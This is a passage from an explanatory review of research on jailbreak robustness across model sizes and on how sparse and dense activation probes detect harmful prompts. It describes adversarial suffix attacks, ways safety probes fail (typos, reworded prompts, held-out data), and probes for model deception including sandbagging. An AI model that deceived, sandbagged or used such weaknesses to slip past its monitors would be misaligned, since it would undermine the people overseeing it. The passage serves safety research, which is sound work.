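If spare capacity makes refusal fragile, small models should generalize better than large ones. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, published in July 2024 by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was an early test of the effect of size. It used Pythia, a family of open language models with similar architectures and the same training data, so fewer differences besides size could affect the results. The researchers turned Pythia models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then added ten tokens to the end of each text to cause mistakes. Before adversarial training, larger models were only slightly more robust, and random variation between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size. After adversarial training, larger models had a much clearer advantage.

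*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On movie reviews, an optimized suffix succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million.

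Adversarial training quickly made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power because each round cost more. Howe and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to other attacks:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
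|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | Suffix from a different, weaker program | Models of every size became more robust |
| Random suffix | Optimized suffix | Small models gained more than large ones |
| Optimized suffix | Optimized text inserted near the end | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Optimized suffix | Optimized text at the beginning | No model reliably became more robust |

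Small models did better in one of these tests, when the training attack was weak. The success rate of attacks on them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The 2024 post had reported that only larger models benefited in this case. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to improve a model that fails almost every time, while larger models start from a better position and need more sophisticated defences.

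Large models did better than small ones when the inserted text was moved away from the end, which is evidence against the idea that less capacity improves generalization. But even large models failed when the text was at the beginning, so they had learned something narrow. The 2024 post suggested that models might learn to ignore suspicious text in the last ten tokens. That rule would work against any program that writes suffixes but fail when the same kind of text comes first.

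Most of these tests used classifiers, but Howe and colleagues also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with suffixes, counting only harmful requests that each model had refused before the attack. The larger chat models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attributed this to safety training, since larger models had also learned more from each round of adversarial training.

### Size, ability and safety training

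Later studies have not found a simple effect of size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven chat models and reports a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, which was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and 62.0% against the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a reward model, which scores other models' answers. The middle size, with three billion parameters, was generally the most robust.

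A model's capability may matter more than its size for resisting jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak 29 target models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because they had received heavy safety training.

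Differences in safety training and ability can make sparsity look helpful or harmful, depending on the test. This table shows the fraction of experts, excluding shared ones, that five models use on each token and the number of plain harmful requests each model refused in the experiments by Siddiky and colleagues.

| Model | Experts used per token | Refusals, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 94 |
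| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7% | 94 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 9% | 82 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 34 |
| Mixtral | 25% | 58 |

The models that use the smallest share of their experts refused plain harmful requests most often, but the ranking reversed under the three jailbreaks that Liang and colleagues used. The original Qwen3 then gave harmless responses only 4 to 9% of the time, compared with 10 to 47% for OLMoE. Neither ranking shows an effect of sparsity, because other differences between the models could explain both. Qwen3's developers may have trained it more thoroughly on plain harmful requests. It is also far more capable, with 94% accuracy on GSM8K against OLMoE's 62%, so it may understand disguised requests that OLMoE cannot decode. A model that misreads a jailbreak can give a harmless response without refusing.

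Giving every model the same safety training would remove one of these differences. Panfilov and colleagues considered doing this for their target models but judged it too expensive and unrepresentative of how developers train models. They mainly compared models within families and gave every model the same safety instructions. A test of sparsity would need far fewer models. One dense model and one mixture of experts, trained on the same data with several random seeds, would be enough for a first result.

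## Sparse and dense classifiers that read a model's activations

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To test the effect of sparsity, researchers train two probes on the same unchanged model, one that uses all the activations and one that uses a few features computed from them, and give both the same prompts. This avoids the differences in training and ability that complicate comparisons between existing models, and it is the cleanest available test of whether sparse rules generalize to new attacks. However, the probes only detect harm, and a model can comply with a request that a probe flags. The results are therefore evidence about the reasoning behind the sparsity hypothesis, but not direct evidence about refusal.

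### How the two kinds of probe work

To train a dense probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. These activations form a list of numbers x, which is several thousand long in a model with nine billion parameters. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b so that

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

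is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

A sparse probe also needs a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Borobia and colleagues used to track features through pruning. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + c,

where vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and c is a constant. Training minimizes the error in this reconstruction while penalizing the use of many features at once. It involves no labels, so nothing directs the autoencoder towards harm. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, such as violence or French text.

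Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained sparse probes in four steps:

1. Run the labelled prompts through the model and the autoencoder.
2. For each feature, compare its average value on positive and negative examples.
3. Keep the k features with the largest differences. They mostly used 16 or 128, from autoencoders with up to a million.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k features.

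The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A sparse probe uses fewer inputs than a dense one, and those inputs come from an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Either difference could explain a poor result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

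### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of nearly the same idea as the sparsity hypothesis. They expected a sparse probe to be less likely than a dense one to overfit to incidental cues, and so to generalize better to new jailbreaks.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They put some of the harmful requests into four jailbreaks, three that used role-play and one that used an optimized suffix. They also made harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words were in a harmful request.

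The training set had 4,046 prompts and the test set had 3,850. The test prompts came from different collections of requests and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. A request labelled harmful kept that label even when the jailbreak worked, so the probes had to detect the user's intent.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New jailbreaks and collections |
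|---|---|---|
| Dense | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One feature | Could not fit the training set | Worse than the dense probe, though the best feature sometimes came close |
| 2 to 50 features | Near-perfect with about 20 features | Worse than the dense probe |

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The sparse probes with five or more features closed most of the gap, but some of it generally remained on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of it.

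Dense probes also did well in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested them on a fixed set of jailbreaks that sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probes were about as robust as fine-tuned language models at a setting that blocked only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. They performed worse when they used fewer of the model's layers.

The DeepMind test is limited evidence about sparsity for two reasons. The dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse probe had almost no room to improve on it. And one of the two new jailbreaks asks the model to play a character, as three of the training jailbreaks did, so it may not count as a new family of attacks.

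The autoencoder caused some of the loss. Smith and colleagues trained another dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, its AUROC was within 0.003 of the original dense probe's. On new prompts, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned autoencoder. This probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of features cannot explain its lower AUROC on new prompts. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for those prompts.

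The researchers also looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One of the best features detected question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences from the data before the final test. They acknowledged that this helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues otherwise.

A test with those cues left in would have tested the hypothesis more directly, since it is about what a classifier learns from misleading data. But a sparse probe might not have performed best on that test either. The question-mark feature was among the most predictive, so a one-feature probe could easily have relied on it.

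### The dispute over the result

Smith and colleagues treated the result as evidence against sparse autoencoders, and their team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier, disagreed, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. Marks saw the experiment as a test of the broader claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and considered the negative result valuable even though the arguments for that claim seemed somewhat weak to begin with.

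If Marks is right, we learn less about autoencoders from the experiment and more about the sparsity hypothesis, which is nearly the same claim about refusal. One of the project's researchers replied that the gap was still large enough to suggest that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. The team disagreed about how much weight to give the test, which was one of several disappointing results.

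Smith and colleagues had become less sure that a perfect autoencoder should perform better. Harmful intent might not reduce to a few concepts, or the autoencoder might have learned the relevant concepts badly. It might also represent incidental cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to use the real ones.

Another commenter suggested that the autoencoder might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmarks'. A sparse probe could then capture the model's concept accurately and still score lower on the benchmarks. The commenter proposed testing instead how well probes predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

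### A probe for harm or a probe for refusal?

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that sparse features transfer much better than dense activations. Their experiment resembles the commenter's proposal.

They looked for features close to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest effect on whether a model began its reply with a refusal. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B mattered for all seven categories of harm they examined. They trained a sparse probe on these features and a dense probe on all the activations, using plain harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both probes on new plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that had succeeded as jailbreaks.

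The first two columns of figures in the table are the published scores. The last column follows from those scores if the correct label for a disguised request was "harmless".

| Model and probe | Score on plain requests | Score on disguised requests | Disguised requests labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Gemma, sparse | 0.88 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97% |
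| Llama, sparse | 0.83 | 0.66 | 34% |

Yeo and colleagues do seem to have scored the test that way. They wrote that a probe able to extract the refusal signal should label disguised harmful requests as harmless, and that the dense probe failed because it kept labelling them harmful. Their random baseline supports this reading. In Gemma, it scored 0 on plain requests and 1.0 on disguised ones, and in Llama it scored 0.99 and 0.01. A probe that gives nearly every request the same label can get such different scores only if the two groups have opposite correct labels.

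A safety monitor should flag a harmful request however the user disguises it. By that standard, Llama's dense probe was excellent and both sparse probes were poor.

The sparse probes seem to have predicted whether the model would refuse. Yeo and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that had worked, which weakened the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, compared with 18% and 10% for jailbreaks that failed. A probe that uses only those features will therefore tend to label a successful jailbreak "harmless".

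A model usually refuses plain harmful requests and answers plain harmless ones, so the training data could not separate harmfulness from refusal. The dense probe could learn either concept, but the sparse probe could use only features chosen for their effect on refusal. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that a few features track refusal on new prompts, but it does not show that sparsity caused the sparse probe's advantage. To show that, Yeo and colleagues would need to compare it with a dense probe trained to predict whether the model refuses.

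### Other subjects and other languages

Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse and dense probes far more widely, on 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence implies another. Sparse probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of data sets. Combining each feature's values across all tokens in a prompt raised their share to 19.6%, but that share fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also use every token.

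For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues made or found test data that differed from the training data. For example, they translated some prompts into another language and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Dense probes generally performed better than sparse ones on this data.

They then tested whether incidental cues explained the sparse probe's poor results in three tasks. For each task, one language model described the probe's eight main features, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, placing features that looked incidental last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For the third, which involved recognizing politicians, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so the score probably fell.

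These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost on the shifted data, so incidental cues were not the main cause of that loss. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature activated on mentions of living rooms and scored 0.99 on English prompts. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase. A sparse rule can thus use the right concept, in a form that people can read and approve, and still fail when the wording changes. A feature that detects harm in plain English could fail on a disguised request for the same reason.

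Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied the more abstract concept of whether a question can be answered from the information provided. They trained probes on questions about short passages. The best single features were about 80% accurate on new questions of this kind, and dense probes about 90%.

Neither method was reliable on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations with missing variables. The dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities. A few features did well on those but badly on yes-or-no questions. Using more features improved accuracy on the training task but not on the others, where no combination beat the best single feature.

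Heindrich and colleagues also found that the autoencoder had good features for some of the other tasks, but training on the passages had not selected them. When they trained on the yes-or-no questions instead, both kinds of probe often performed much worse. The unanswerable questions in that set were all made by mismatching questions and passages, so the training data showed only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

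Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse probes to detect personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that these probes generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. The task may suit sparse probes because, as Smith and colleagues noted, they do better when a single feature closely matches the concept. Such a match seems more likely for a phone number than for harmful intent.

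### Why dense probes fail on some new data

Dense probes can also fail completely. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained them on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across models and training sets.

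| Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly, a new collection of harmless instructions | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench, new harmful requests | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench, new harmful requests | 0.4% to 43.4% |

The probes missed most of these requests, even though they were undisguised. But when Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

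To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8 to 37% of the altered ones as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when a language model reworded the altered prompts, so the probes had apparently relied more on sentence structure than on content.

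The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probes may classify almost any unfamiliar prompt as harmless, as they did with most of HarmBench. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would help to check this. But the probes also relied on individual words, since they flagged 40 to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts containing words like "kill".

The training data probably explain much of the difference from the DeepMind result. The harmful prompts, from ForbiddenQuestions, are questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, are mostly instructions, so a probe would have done well in training by classifying questions as harmful. HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions, so the same probe would classify them as harmless. Smith and colleagues had found and removed the opposite cue. Their training set also included harmless prompts with harmful text inside them,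 so a probe that relied on alarming words would have made mistakes during training. Wang and colleagues' training sets had no such examples.

The two studies also used different metrics, AUROC and accuracy. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy depends on a threshold. For example, a probe might flag every prompt that scores above 0.5. If all the harmful prompts in a new data set score 0.4 and all the harmless ones score 0.1, the AUROC is 1, but the probe flags nothing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice, since a threshold set on one data set did not carry over to another. Its probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of the failures that Wang and colleagues found might therefore be due to the threshold, although a new threshold would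 not stop a probe from confusing prompts about bread with prompts about bombs.

Ordinary typing errors can push malicious prompts below a probe's detection threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a dense probe on 29 data sets to detect malicious prompts, then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

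A larger classifier that read the same token lost about as much, 12.5 points, so the number of parameters made little difference. Which tokens the probe read mattered more, since probes that used every token in the prompt lost at most 0.5 points. Adding typing errors to the training data raised detection on the damaged prompts to 93.8%. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations at the end of that text raised detection to 98.7%.

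David and colleagues then applied a stricter test, taken from Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), that leaves an entire data set out of training. Six of the 17 data sets in that earlier benchmark contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well in an ordinary test by recognizing which data set a prompt came from. When whole data sets were left out, the AUROC of five kinds of dense probe fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing errors.

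### Choosing the right features

A model can represent more concepts than it has activations if the directions for different concepts overlap. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why this can make a dense probe fail. They estimate that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity can recover them from about 920 activations, but a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. A linear probe may therefore work on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. A jailbreak can be a new combination, such as a crime inside a story when the training data had only crimes in plain questions and stories about harmless subjects.

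In principle this favours sparse methods, but the autoencoders Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained also failed on new combinations, mainly because they had learned substantially wrong directions for their features. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that solves for the active features separately for each input did not close the gap. That method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the true directions, which they knew because they had generated the data. Sparse rules might therefore generalize well with the right features, but the methods tested could not learn those features when the number of concepts was large.

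Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, obtained a similar result without an autoencoder. They trained probes to detect deception by Llama-3.1-8B in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) and a false report about insider trading. The possible inputs to the probes were principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most.

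| Inputs to the probe | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model judged likely to generalize | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled examples from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row used about 15 components, so a probe could transfer much better with a small set of inputs than with all the activations. But finding the best set required labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer facing an unseen attack does not have. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, which is the closest equivalent to ordinary pruning, gave no real improvement over using all the activations. Choosing the components with the most variance did not work on these two tasks either.

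The language model had no examples from the new tasks. For each component, it described the contrast between the training examples that activated the component most and least, and the component was then rated on how well that contrast was likely to generalize. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the components that got the top score both times. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging, the task least like the training data. The experiment used one model and one training set, so it is unclear how often such judgments would help. Marks had argued for a similar approach in the dispute over the DeepMind test, saying that it is fairer to test interpretability with experiments in which people use their understanding to accept or reject features.

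Sparse features may also be more useful for changing a model's behaviour than for classifying its inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected features while the model runs. The researchers chose the features using only attacks that wrap a request in other text, then tested the defence on unseen attacks that rewrite the request. In every model, it balanced safety and usefulness better on these attacks than the strongest method that shifts the dense activations. The difference was greatest in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dense method badly damaged usefulness. This agrees with the *AttentionSwitch* experiments, where a sparse correction to a dense model also worked better than a full one.
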